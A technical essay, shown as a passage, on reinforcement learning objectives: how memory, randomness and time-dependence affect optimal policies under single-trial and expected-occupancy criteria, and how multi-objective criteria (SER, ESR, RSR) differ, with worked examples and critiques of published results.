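Fix a state s and a step t, and let X be 1 if the agent takes a particular action there and 0 if not. Group the trials by their history h up to that point. Then

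Var(X) = E[Var(X|h)] + Var(E[X|h]).

Under the best deterministic policy with memory, the history determines the action, so the first term is zero. All the variance comes from the second term, which measures how much the best action depends on the past. At M in the three-visit example, the policy goes right after half of the histories and left after the other half, which gives a variance of ¼, the same as a fair coin's. An observer who cannot see where the agent started cannot distinguish the other-side policy from a coin flip.

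Mutti and colleagues conclude that the best memoryless policy for a single trial must also randomise whenever the second term is positive. This doesn't follow, because the equation describes the memoryless copy of the best policy, which need not be the best memoryless policy. In the three-visit example, the deterministic policy of always going left scores 1.252 bits, the same as the coin flip.

The same is true in general for the memoryless policies that they consider, whose rule may change with the time step. The single-trial score is the sum, over complete histories, of each history's probability times its utility. Since each step happens only once in a trial, the action probabilities for a given state and step enter each history's probability at most once. The score is therefore linear in them, and moving all the probability to the best action does not lower it. Repeating this for every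 state and step gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. A memoryless policy is thus limited by having to treat different pasts alike, not by whether it randomises.

A memoryless policy's loss depends on how often the past matters. It loses nothing in trials where it takes the same actions as the best policy with memory. Its expected loss is therefore at most the probability that its actions differ from that policy's, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest utilities of a trial. For the coin flip, this bound is 0.5 × (1.585 − 0.918) = 0.333 bits, which equals the actual loss. Mutti and colleagues derive a more detailed upper bound from the same idea.

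Their lower bound is less useful. It multiplies a similar probability by the difference in score between the best and second-best policies, but the second-best policy can be randomised. A policy that follows the best one in all but one trial in a million scores almost as well, and the deviations can be made rarer still, so the difference shrinks to zero.

The three-visit example shows that memoryless policies can fall strictly short. If the agent goes right from M with probability p, it crosses to the other side with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for every p. Every memoryless policy therefore scores 1.252 bits, while a policy with memory can score 1.585.

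### Memory and the clock

Knowing the time step can substitute for memory. If the start state is fixed and transitions are deterministic, the best deterministic policy produces the same trial every time. A memoryless policy that knows the time step can reproduce that trial by following a list of actions, one for each step, so memory is unnecessary even for the single-trial objective.

In the two-room example from their 2022 exploration paper, Mutti and colleagues call the strategy of touring one room and then the other "inherently non-Markovian", but their definition of a Markovian policy allows a different rule at each step. If the moves are deterministic, a policy that goes left at the first step and right at the step when the first tour ends is Markovian under that definition. The strategy is impossible only for a stationary policy, which uses the same rule at every step.

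In the three-visit example, the agent starts at random in L or R and is in M at the second step of every trial, so it can't tell which side it came from using only the state and the time step. Random transitions can have the same effect. If the agent always started in one place and then moved at random to L or R, it would face the same choice in M at the third step.

Santos and colleagues compare the three kinds of policy in one environment, which is close to an endless version of the three-visit example. The agent starts on the left or the right with equal chance and moves to the middle. It then repeatedly chooses a side and returns to the middle. The designer wants the agent to spend equal discounted time on the two sides, so the cost to minimise is the sum of the squares of the two shares. Santos and colleagues prove that, for every discount factor between 0 and 1, some time-dependent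 policy has a lower single-trial cost than every stationary one, and some policy with memory has a lower cost than every time-dependent one.

The costs at γ = 0.9 show the size of each step:

| Policy in the middle | What it uses | Single-trial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the same side | State | 0.2344 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | State and randomness | 0.1530 |
| Alternate, always beginning with the right | State and clock | 0.1445 |
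| Alternate, beginning with the side opposite the start | State, clock and memory | 0.1400 |

The best stationary policy is to flip a coin. Randomness helps here because a stationary policy uses the same probabilities every time the agent returns to the middle, so the score is not linear in those probabilities. Randomness doesn't help when the policy can depend on time, because the agent can alternate between actions instead.

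But the random first visit adds to one side's share, and a policy with only a clock can't correct for this because it has no record of which side was visited. Even if all the later visits balance perfectly, the cost is 0.1435, so no time-dependent policy can match the last row. The gain from memory is small in this environment because only the first visit is random. Replacing a fixed side with a coin reduces the cost far more than replacing the coin with a clock, or the clock with memory.

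### What the published experiments compare

In all three simulations by Mutti and colleagues, the single-trial policy does better, but the results can't show how much of the improvement comes from memory. The expected-occupancy policy is stationary, so it can't use the current time step or the history. The two policies were also optimised over different time scales. Mutti and colleagues found the stationary policy by maximising the utility over long-run occupancies, for which arrivals and departures balance in every state. They then tested it in trials of 5 to 12 steps, where the starting state still matters and the best long-run occupancy may not be the best one available.

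In the exploration problem, the single-trial policy visits each of the three states twice in six steps. If the start is fixed and the moves are deterministic, the agent can do this without memory by following a timetable. In the imitation problem, the agent has to spend four of its twelve steps in one state and eight in the other. It doesn't need memory here even if the start is random, provided that it can stay or switch at will. It can switch on its first move, so that it has visited each state once, and then follow a fixed timetable with three more visits to the state that needs four and seven more to the state that needs eight.

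The investment problem is a better candidate for needing memory. The agent begins in a risky state with a reward of 10, from which it may fall into a penalty state with no reward. It also has access to a safer state with a reward of 1. Two agents may be in the same state at the same step but have collected very different rewards, and the one that has already collected a large reward may do better by taking less risk, or more. A policy that depends only on the state and the time step can't distinguish between them.

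There is a complication, because the score here, the average of the worst 40% of outcomes, is a property of many trials and not of one. Mutti and colleagues describe ordinary dynamic programming over histories, which needs a score for each completed trial. The usual remedy is to write the average of the worst share α of a total reward X as the highest value, over all thresholds η, of

η − E[max(η − X, 0)] / α.

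For a fixed η, this is an expected per-trial score, so the history argument applies and a deterministic policy with memory is enough. The designer then searches for the best η.

None of the three experiments isolates the effect of memory. That would require a third policy in each problem: the best time-dependent memoryless policy for the same single-trial objective. The difference in that objective between this policy and the policy with memory would be the value of memory alone. In the three-visit example, this difference is the full 0.333 bits.

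### Several trials, in sequence or in parallel

When the designer pools n trials before applying F, the kind of policy needed depends on what the agent knows about the other trials. Mutti and colleagues distinguish trials that run one after another, parallel trials with communication, and parallel trials without it. The two-visit example, where the agent starts in M and moves once to L or R, shows the differences even with n = 2. The pooled distribution scores 1.5 bits if the two trials go to different sides and 1 bit if they go to the same side.

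If the trials run in sequence and the agent remembers earlier ones, it can go left in the first trial and right in the second, which gives 1.5 bits every time. In general, n trials of T steps form one long trial of nT steps, in which the environment returns to a random starting state after every T steps. The pooled distribution is the empirical distribution of this long trial, so the single-trial theorem applies, and a deterministic policy is enough if its memory lasts from one trial to the next.

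The 1/n formula for the gap no longer applies, because the trials are not independent. The second trial compensates for the first, which makes the gap zero at n = 2. Averaged over both trials, the visits have the same distribution as those of a coin flip. Laroche and colleagues make the more general point that even when the policy changes from one trial to the next, a single memoryless policy can reproduce the occupancy of the whole collection of trials. It does not reproduce the compensation between them.

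Suppose n workers run in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, while a central controller sees all their states and chooses all their actions. This is also one large trial. Its state is the list of the workers' states, its action is the list of their actions, and its history contains everything that has happened to any of them. A deterministic policy with memory is again enough. In the two-visit example, the controller sends one worker left and the other right.

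Neither arrangement is always better. When trials run in sequence, a later trial can respond to the complete outcome of an earlier one, but not the reverse. When workers run in parallel and communicate, each can respond to the others' luck so far, but not to what happens to them later.

When workers cannot communicate, Mutti and colleagues assume that they all follow the same policy and that each sees only its own history. In the two-visit example, a deterministic policy sends both workers to the same side and scores 1 bit. A policy that goes left with probability p sends them to different sides with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. At that value, they separate half of the time and score 1.25 bits on average. No shared policy can do better, so randomness is necessary even though the objective is an average over batches of actual trials. Mutti and colleagues prove the need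 for randomness using a seven-state environment with seven-step trials, where the best policy has to choose at random at two junctions.

The single-trial proof fails here because no central decision-maker knows the joint history. The shared policy also enters the score once for each worker, so the score is no longer linear in the policy's action probabilities, as in 2p(1 − p). This nonlinearity arises only because the workers share a policy. If the designer could give each worker its own policy in advance, one would always go left and the other always right, scoring 1.5 bits without communication or randomness. More generally, with the other workers' policies fixed, the score is linear in the probabilities with which one worker picks among its deterministic policies, so some assignment of deterministic policies is always optimal.

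The shared coin scores 1.39 bits with four workers and approaches the ideal of 1.5 bits, the expected-occupancy score, as the number of workers grows. A deterministic shared policy stays at 1 bit. More independent trials can also make memory less valuable. In the three-visit example, the coin flip scores almost as well as the other-side policy with ten independent trials.

Mutti and colleagues also consider deterministic shared policies. They state that, when transitions are deterministic, the best such policy for one trial is also the best for any number of independent trials. This requires a fixed start, which makes every worker repeat the same trial, and it can fail with a random start. Suppose an agent starts in X or Y with equal chance and then moves to A or B. In one trial every policy visits two different states and scores 1 bit, so always moving to A is as good as any other policy.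 With two workers, always moving to A averages 1.25 bits, while moving from X to A and from Y to B averages 1.5.

The bound on the loss from giving up randomness is too loose to be useful in practice. It is of order LT√S and, with the constants from the proof, always exceeds the maximum possible loss of 2L.

When transitions are random, the environment can supply some of the randomness that the coin provided. In another example from the same paper, the agent passes through two states and then chooses between "up" and "down". "Up" always leads to one new state. "Down" leads to either of two other new states with probability α/2 each, and otherwise back to an old one. For a single trial, "up" is better whenever α is below 1, because it always reaches a new state. With two independent workers and α close to 1, "up" still scores 1.585 bits, since both workers visit the same three states. "Down"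 scores about 1.75 bits, because the workers reach different new states in about half of the batches.

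## The same split with several objectives

Designers often describe a task by several totals instead of a state distribution. A taxi company may want many trips for each of two groups of passengers, and a hospital may want treatments that work well and have few side effects. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward vector at each step, with one entry per objective. The sum of these vectors over a trial is the return vector, G. One policy may do better than another on one objective and worse on a second, so the designer needs a utility function u that turns the vector into a single score, or "scalarises" it.

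The designer can apply u after averaging over trials or before:

- scalarised expected returns (SER), u(E[G]), is the utility of the average return vector;
- expected scalarised returns (ESR), E[u(G)], is the average utility of the return vectors of single trials.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) traces SER to a 1982 paper by White and a 2013 survey, and ESR to a 2018 paper by Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, which gave ESR its own learning algorithm. But the 2013 survey, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues), had already defined both and called SER the standard formulation. SER largely remained the standard. According to *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), planning and reinforcement learning researchers worked almost exclusively with SER, while game theorists mostly used ESR, perhaps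 because most game-theoretic models describe a single play. Recent theory such as *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still concerns concave functions of expected returns.

### From return vectors to state distributions

SER and ESR are special cases of the expected-occupancy and single-trial objectives. Let r_i(s,a) be the reward on objective i for taking action a in state s, and let d_1(s,a) be the share of a trial's T steps at which the agent does so. The total on objective i is then

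G_i = T × Σ_{s,a} r_i(s,a) d_1(s,a).

If R is the matrix with one row of rewards per objective, this becomes G = T R d_1, so the return vector is a linear function of the empirical distribution. Now define F(d) = u(T R d). Scoring each trial gives

E[u(G)] = E[F(d_1)],

which is the single-trial objective. Since the average of d_1 is d^π, the average return vector is T R d^π, and scoring it gives

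u(E[G]) = F(d^π),

which is the expected-occupancy objective. For discounted returns, 1/(1−γ) replaces T. Averaging the return vectors of n trials before applying u gives the n-trial objective.

The derivation assumes that the state and action determine the reward. If the reward is random, the designer can make its outcome part of the next state and give the reward in that state.

The translation also works in reverse. Suppose each state has its own objective, and each visit to the state earns a reward of 1 on that objective. The return vector is then the list of visit counts, and any function of the state distribution is a utility of that vector. The two fields study the same problem in principle, but a multi-objective problem usually has a few objectives, while a state distribution has one entry per state.

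### What carries over and what gets easier

If u is concave, so is F, and by Jensen's inequality SER is never lower than ESR. For a smooth u, the gap is again about −tr(QC)/(2n), but Q now contains the second derivatives of u, and C is the covariance matrix of the return vector. With two objectives, both matrices are two-by-two, regardless of the number of states. Variation in state visits contributes to the gap only if it changes the total returns, so two routes through different states with the same totals produce no gap.

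Some popular utilities are neither concave nor convex. One is the product of two returns, for which

E[G_1 G_2] − E[G_1] E[G_2] = Cov(G_1, G_2).

ESR is therefore higher than SER if the two returns tend to be high in the same trials, and lower if one tends to be high when the other is low.

The results on memory and randomness also carry over. Under SER, the best policy may need randomness but not memory, while under ESR it may need memory but not randomness. A record of accumulated rewards can help under SER only if the agent is not allowed to randomise, although Mertens and colleagues write that the agent's state has to include this record under both criteria.

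*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step example in which u is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. At the second step, the agent chooses between a compromise action and two actions that each favour one objective. The best SER policy picks each one-sided action half the time, which scores log 25 on the average return vector but only log 9 in each trial. The best ESR policy always picks the compromise, which scores log 16 on both measures. If the first step instead gives rewards of (2, 0), the best second action under ESR is the one that favours the second objective, so the best choice in the same state depends on the rewards so far.

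The agent needs to know only its current state, the time step and the running total of its reward vector. The return vector is this total plus the rewards still to come. The state and time step determine which future rewards are achievable, and the past affects the final score only through the total. For a general function F of the state distribution, the agent would need the visit count of every state, which can be a much longer record.

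An environment with ten states has about 10 million possible sets of visit counts after 20 steps. Two objectives that each give a reward of 0 or 1 per step have at most 21 × 21 = 441 possible pairs of running totals. The reduction is smaller if rewards take many different values, and it can disappear if nearly every history has its own pair of totals.

Kim and colleagues also compared the two criteria in a simulated taxi task, with one objective for each of two passenger groups. They trained policies on a fixed dataset and ran each for 100 trials. The ESR policy consistently served both groups within a trial. The SER policy served only one group per trial, sometimes one and sometimes the other, so its service was balanced only on average. SER neither requires nor penalises this specialisation. In one state at step 25, when the taxi had served group 1 three times, the ESR policy switched to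 group 2, while the SER policy continued with group 1.

The same paper puts both criteria into one formula. An inner function scores each trial on one or more scales, and an outer function combines the averages of those scores. A linear inner function gives SER, and a linear outer function gives ESR. If both are nonlinear, the designer can value balance both within each trial and on average. In the taxi task, gradually moving the nonlinearity from the inner to the outer function made one-sided trials more common.

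### A lottery with two objectives

The choice of criterion can reverse a preference even with a single decision. Suppose a taxi driver serves two groups and must choose between two shifts, and u is the smaller of the groups' trip totals. The first shift gives ten trips to one group and none to the other, and each group is equally likely to get the ten. The second shift always gives four trips to each group.

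| Shift | Possible returns | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Certain option | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The lottery is better under SER, and the certain option is better under ESR. The lottery's SER score is calculated from its average of five trips per group, a balance that no single lottery shift produces.

If the company applies u to the average of several independent shifts, the lottery's score rises from 0 towards 5 as the number of shifts grows. With two shifts it is 2.5, since half of the time both shifts favour the same group. It is still below the certain option with fifteen shifts, at 3.95, and above it with sixteen, at 4.02. The gap to 5 shrinks roughly as 4/√n instead of 1/n because the minimum has a kink where the two totals are equal.

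*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar medical example, where utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort. One treatment gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal chance, and the other always gives (0.45, 0.45). The certain treatment scores 0.2025 under both SER and ESR. The risky one scores 0.25 under SER but zero under ESR, because one factor is zero in every outcome.

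ESR is not always the more cautious criterion. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with the convex utility x_1² + x_2², which rewards extreme outcomes. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, 18 to 12.02, but the second scores slightly higher under ESR, 19.4 to 19, because of its rare large payoff.

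With one objective and an increasing u, SER simply picks the policy with the highest average return, but ESR can pick a different one. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining company that earns money for each unit it extracts but suffers a loss if it extracts too little to fulfil its contracts. Suppose each unit earns 1, the contracts require 10 units, and a breach costs 8. Normal operations always yield 11 units, while risky exploration yields 0 or 24 with equal chance. Exploration averages 12 units, so it wins under SER by 12 to 11. Under ESR it scores (−8 + 24)/2 = 8 and loses to normal operations, which still score 11, because half of the exploration runs breach the contracts.

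### Applying the utility at every step

The designer can also apply u to the reward vector at each step and add up the results. Mertens and colleagues call this the returns of scalarised rewards (RSR):

E[Σ_t γ^t u(r_t)],

where r_t is the reward vector at step t. With a linear u and the same discounting, RSR agrees with SER and ESR. With a nonlinear u, all three can favour different policies.

For example, suppose each taxi shift has two steps and u is still the smaller of two numbers. One policy serves each group in turn, earning (4, 0) and then (0, 4). Another picks a group by tossing a coin and earns 5 for that group at both steps. A third carries passengers from both groups together, which is slower, and earns (1, 1) at each step.

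| Policy | Returns of one shift | RSR | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve each group in turn | (4, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Pick one group by coin | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Serve both groups together | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A different policy scores highest under each criterion. Balance achieved over several steps doesn't count under RSR. Balance within a trial counts under ESR, and balance across trials also counts under SER.

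RSR is the easiest of the three to work with because u(r(s,a)) is an ordinary reward. But u is applied to each step's reward before the rewards are summed, so RSR can't represent a preference about totals.

RSR is appropriate when the harm or benefit happens at once. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car that hits obstacles. Injury rises nonlinearly with the force of a collision, and many light knocks do not add up to one severe crash. Applying u to the total force would treat many light knocks as equivalent to one severe crash.

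### When the utility is unknown

A designer may have to train an agent before knowing how its user values the objectives. The mining company, for example, may be unsure how much a broken contract would harm its reputation. The usual solution is to learn a set of policies and let the user choose one later. The set should contain an optimal policy for every utility function the user might have and be as small as possible.

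Under SER, the designer can compare policies by their average return vectors. One vector Pareto dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy's vector dominates its own. If u is increasing, the user never needs a policy outside the front, because a policy that dominates it would score higher.

The convex hull is a smaller set that leaves out any policy whose average vector is dominated by a weighted average of other policies' vectors. It contains an optimal policy for every linear utility. SER and ESR agree when u is linear, so the hull is enough for both criteria in that case. If the agent may draw one of the hull's policies at random for each trial, the resulting mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, so the hull is then enough for SER with any increasing utility.

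Suppose three deterministic policies always return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. An equal mixture of the first two averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4), so the convex hull leaves out the third policy. If utility is the minimum of the two objectives, the user loses nothing from this omission under SER, because the mixture scores 5 and the third policy scores 4. Under ESR, the mixture is the lottery from the taxi example and scores 0, so the user needs the third policy, which still scores 4.

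The problem also arises with other utilities. If u is the sum of the square roots of the two returns, the lottery scores about 4.47 under SER and 3.16 under ESR, while (4, 4) scores 4 under both. Comparing average vectors more carefully cannot solve the problem, because the lottery and a policy that always returns (5, 5) have the same average vector, but with the minimum as utility their ESR scores are 0 and 5, respectively.

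### Comparing whole distributions

For ESR, the designer therefore has to keep the distribution of each policy's return vector. Hayes and colleagues compare these distributions with a test called ESR dominance. The test uses the probability that every return is at or below a threshold set for its objective. Policy A ESR-dominates policy B if this probability is never higher for A than for B and is lower for at least one set of thresholds. The ESR set contains the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.

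Both taxi shifts pass this test and stay in the ESR set, because neither dominates the other. With thresholds (4, 4), the certain option is always at or below the threshold on both objectives and the lottery never is, which counts against the certain option. With thresholds (0, 10), the lottery is at or below both thresholds half of the time and the certain option never is, which counts against the lottery.

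Hayes and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with five one-step options, where their algorithm had to learn the distributions from samples. One option returns (0, 1) with probability 0.4 and (5, 4) otherwise, for an average of (3, 2.8). Another returns (2, 0) with probability 0.7 and (4, 5) otherwise, for an average of (2.6, 1.5). The Pareto front contains only the first, but the ESR set contains both. A user who needs at least 2 on the first objective would choose the second option because it always returns that much, while the first returns 0 on that objective 40% of the time.

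The test does not protect every user, though. Hayes and colleagues present the ESR set as suitable for all increasing utilities, but their proof for two objectives assumes that

∂²u / ∂x_1∂x_2 ≤ 0.

This means an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the agent already has more of the other. The sum of square roots satisfies this condition, but the product and the minimum do not, because they make extra trips for one group more valuable when the other group is well served.

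The ESR set can drop the option that a user prefers. This happens when the lottery over (10, 0) and (0, 10) is compared with a matched lottery over (0, 0) and (10, 10), where every outcome has probability 1/2. On each objective separately, both lotteries give 0 or 10 with equal chance. Only the matched lottery can leave both groups with nothing, and the original lottery ESR-dominates it, so the ESR set drops the matched lottery. But a user whose utility is the minimum of the two objectives prefers the matched lottery, which has an ESR of 5, while the original has an ESR of 0.

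Hayes and colleagues also give a version of the test based on the probability of exceeding the thresholds. They treat the two versions as interchangeable, but the matched lottery is a counterexample. It exceeds (5, 5) half of the time and the original lottery never does, so neither dominates under the second version. Röpke and colleagues attribute a related limitation of the ESR set to an implicit assumption that the objectives vary independently.

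Röpke and colleagues define a stricter test, distributional dominance, which also requires at least one objective alone to have a strictly better distribution. The policies that no other policy dominates in this sense form the distributional undominated set. This set always contains the Pareto front, because distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance of the averages. It also contains the matched lottery in the original example, because neither objective alone has a better distribution under the other lottery. But if the matched lottery's good outcome is (9, 9) instead of (10, 10), the set excludes it, although its ESR under the minimum is still 4.5, against 0 for the other lottery.

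Their guarantee for ESR has the same condition on u, which they state. This condition excludes the product utility in their medical example, although the set still includes the certain treatment there. A test that is safe for every increasing utility must compare the probabilities of many more sets of outcomes than those defined by one threshold per objective.

Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set, the convex distributional undominated set, which leaves out policies whose distributions are dominated by a mixture of other policies' distributions. Leaving them out is safe for users who satisfy the condition on u, because a mixture's ESR is the weighted average of its policies' ESRs. If the mixture has a higher ESR than some policy, at least one policy in the mixture does too. Unlike the convex hull, this set keeps the (4, 4) policy, because the lottery over (10, 0) and (0, 10) does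 not dominate it as a distribution.

Keeping distributions leaves a much larger set to choose from. Röpke and colleagues generated five random environments in each of three sizes and learned the distributional undominated set for two objectives.

| Environment | Policies in the distributional undominated set | Share also in the convex distributional set | Share also on the Pareto front | Share also on the convex hull |
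|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

These are averages, and the counts are approximate because the algorithm merged similar distributions to limit memory use. In the largest environments, the convex distributional set would still leave a user whose utility applies to single trials with more than 300 policies to choose from, while the Pareto front has about twenty.

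## Computing policies for several objectives

A user who can write down the utility function before training needs only one policy instead of a set of hundreds. That policy is still harder to find than one for an ordinary reward. The Bellman equation, which most planning and learning algorithms rely on, fails for different reasons under ESR and SER, so the two criteria need different algorithms.

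### Two ways the Bellman equation fails

With an ordinary reward, the value of a state is

V(s) = max_a ( r(s,a) + E[V(s′)] ),

where s′ is the next state. An algorithm can therefore pick the best action in each state without looking at the rest of the problem. Two facts make this possible. Rewards from earlier in the trial add the same amount to every option, so they cannot change which option is best. And the overall score is an average over everything that chance could bring, so a better choice in one state raises the score by the same amount whatever happens elsewhere.

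Under ESR, earlier rewards can change which action is best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that this happens because u(past + future) does not, in general, equal u(past) + u(future). Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2022) use a test problem with this property, called Fishwood, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent either fishes, which yields a fish 25% of the time, or looks for wood, which yields a piece 65% of the time. Cooking one fish takes two pieces of wood, and the utility is the number of fish the agent can cook. Suppose one step remains. If the agent has two pieces of wood and no fish, it should fish, which gives an expected utility of 0.25, while looking for wood gives 0. If it has one piece of wood and one fish, it should look for wood, which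 gives 0.65, while fishing gives 0.

The remedy, as before, is to include the running total of the reward vector (the accrued return) in the state. If R is the accrued return and t the time step, then

V_t(s, R) = max_a E[V_{t+1}(s′, R + r)],

and the value at the end of the trial is u(R). This is an ordinary Bellman equation on a larger set of states.

Under SER, the best action depends on what happens in other branches, meaning the courses the run could have taken but did not. Suppose the utility u is the smaller of two returns. Half the time, the agent receives (8, 0) and the run ends. Otherwise, the agent chooses between (0, 8) and (4, 4).

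| Agent's choice | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 8) | (4, 4) | 4 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | (6, 2) | 2 | 2 |

SER favours (0, 8) because it balances the (8, 0) that the agent gets in the other half of the trials. ESR favours (4, 4) because neither (8, 0) nor (0, 8) has any value on its own.

Adding the accrued return to the state does not help with SER. Suppose nature gave (0, 8) instead of (8, 0). The agent would face the same choice with nothing collected so far, but (4, 4) would now be better under SER, scoring 2 rather than 0. The probability of the other branch also matters. If nature gives (8, 0) only a quarter of the time, the best policy picks (0, 8) one time in three. Its average return is (4, 4), which scores 4. Always picking (0, 8) scores 2, and always picking (4, 4) scores 3.

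Replanning midway can also lower a policy's SER score. In the original example, an agent that reaches the choice and considers only the outcomes still possible compares a utility of 0 for (0, 8) with 4 for (4, 4). It then picks (4, 4), which lowers the policy's SER score from 4 to 2.

### Why Q-learning misses the SER optimum

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley showed in 2022 that a common learning method has this problem. In their test environment, Space Traders, an agent flies a shipment from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. It makes only two decisions, choosing one of three routes for each leg, and a failure on either leg ends the trip.

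| Route | Success, A to B | Average time, A to B | Success, B to A | Average time, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 100% | 12 | 100% | 10 |
| Direct | 90% | 5.5 | 90% | 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85% | 0 | 85% | 0 |

The designer wants the fastest policy that completes at least 88% of trips. Time and completion rate are both averages over trips, so this is an SER goal. Of the nine deterministic policies, the best flies out directly and returns indirectly, completing 90% of trips in an average of 14.5 time units. A faster randomised policy teleports out and returns indirectly on 80% of trips and flies indirectly both ways on the rest, completing exactly 88% in an average of 11.2 time units. The studies of Space Traders looked only for the best deterministic policy.

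Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, examined why learners miss the best policy. Their baseline was multi-objective Q-learning, which estimates a vector of future returns for each action in each state and ranks the actions by applying the utility to those vectors. The state includes a running total of the expected rewards so far. In 20 training runs of 20,000 episodes each, the baseline found the best policy once. In 13, it settled on flying out indirectly and returning directly, which also completes 90% of trips but takes 19.9 time units.

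The mistake starts at planet B. From there, the direct route succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the threshold, and is faster than the indirect route, so the learner returns directly however it reached B. But if it also flew out directly, a tenth of all trips failed before B, and the overall success rate is only 81%. The running total at B doesn't reflect those failures. It is zero for every outward route because the reward for success comes only at the end of a trip. Once the learner has settled on a direct return, only the indirect outward route meets the threshold.

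Noise in the estimates can separately cause failure. With a constant learning rate, a few lucky or unlucky trips can push an estimated success rate across the threshold and change which policy looks best. Ding and colleagues removed most of this noise by gradually reducing the learning rate to zero during training. They tested both learning-rate settings with several changes to the method or the task. The table shows how many of 20 runs ended with the best deterministic policy.

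| Method | Constant learning rate | Learning rate reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of −1 for each failure | 10 | 20 |
| Same reward, one extra state on the direct route | 0 | Not reported |
| Statistics from other episodes (MOSS) | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS, with the time costs of the two legs swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment to a whole policy at the start | 14 | 20 |

With the noise removed, the baseline made the same error in all 20 runs, ending with the slower policy. The −1 reward helps because it adds the missing information to the running total. After a direct outward flight, the expected total is −0.1, which pushes a direct return below the adjusted threshold. But this depends on when the penalty arrives. Adding a state to the direct route delays the failure, so the running total at B is again zero.

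MOSS (multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning) deals with the other branches more directly. For each state, it estimates the probability that an episode visits it and the average return of episodes that don't. It then ranks actions by their estimated effect on the average over all episodes. However, its statistics include the learner's random exploratory actions. When the travel times of the two legs are swapped, the best policy flies out indirectly and always reaches B. Exploration makes reaching B look less certain, so a direct return appears to miss the threshold. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (Ding, 2022) tested a version with separate phases for learning and gathering statistics, but this did not solve the problem either.

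If the learner commits to a whole policy before the trip, it never chooses an action at B, so it avoids the problem there. The remaining errors all come from noise and disappear when the learning rate falls to zero. But the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Three actions and ten states already give 59,049 policies.

These counts come from one small task with a hard threshold, which makes noise unusually harmful. Noise would probably do less harm with a smoother utility. The error at B, however, does not depend on learning, and it occurs in the branch example even when the values are exact.

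### Optimising the average return

An algorithm for SER therefore has to consider the whole policy at once. For a concave utility, it can do so by choosing occupancies instead of actions. Let d_t(s,a) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. The problem is to maximise

u( Σ_t Σ_{s,a} d_t(s,a) r(s,a) ),

where r(s,a) is the reward vector. As with the entropy of the occupancy, the constraints are linear and the problem is convex. The best occupancies then determine a memoryless policy.

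In the branch example, let x be the probability that a trial ends in (0, 8) and y the probability that it ends in (4, 4). Then x + y = ½, and the average return is (4 + 4y, 8x + 4y). The smaller entry is largest at x = ½ and y = 0, so the agent should always pick (0, 8). The constant 4 in the first entry comes from the other branch, and a calculation restricted to the agent's own choice would omit it.

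A solver for this problem needs to know the transition probabilities. A learner without them can use a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the score. If J is the average return vector of the current policy, the chain rule gives

∇u(J) = Σ_i (∂u/∂J_i) ∇J_i.

Each ∇J_i is an ordinary policy gradient for one objective, and the slopes of u act as weights. If u is the sum of the logarithms and the averages are 2 and 8, the weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so a small increase in the first objective counts four times as much as an equal increase in the second. The weights depend on J, the average over all branches, which is how the other branches affect each decision.

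*Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (2021) uses this approach for games with a single decision. It averages the actions' estimated return vectors, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and applies u to the result. For problems with many steps, Mertens and colleagues use NLPPO, which also estimates the values before applying the utility. Ding and colleagues recommend policy-based methods for future work because they avoid separate decisions in each state, but note that most of them produce randomised policies, which are unacceptable in some applications.

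Such a learner has to estimate J from a limited number of trials. If it applies u to the average of each batch and then averages the results, it optimises the n-trial objective for that batch size, not SER. With the two taxi shifts from the lottery example, a learner using batches of fifteen shifts would choose the certain option, although the lottery is better under SER. A running average over many batches reduces this bias.

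### Learning from the utility of single trials

For ESR, small problems can be solved exactly when the state includes the accrued return. An algorithm starts from the last step, where the value is u(R), and works backwards through every combination of state, time step and accrued return. Larger problems need sampling or approximation.

Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé's method from 2018, Expected Utility Policy Gradient (EUPG), learns from sampled trials. At each step, the policy sees the current state s_t, the time step t and the accrued return R_t⁻, and chooses an action a_t. When the trial ends, the algorithm adds to each R_t⁻ the return R_t⁺ that followed, and applies u to the sum. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

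−Σ_t u(R_t⁻ + R_t⁺) log π(a_t | s_t, R_t⁻, t).

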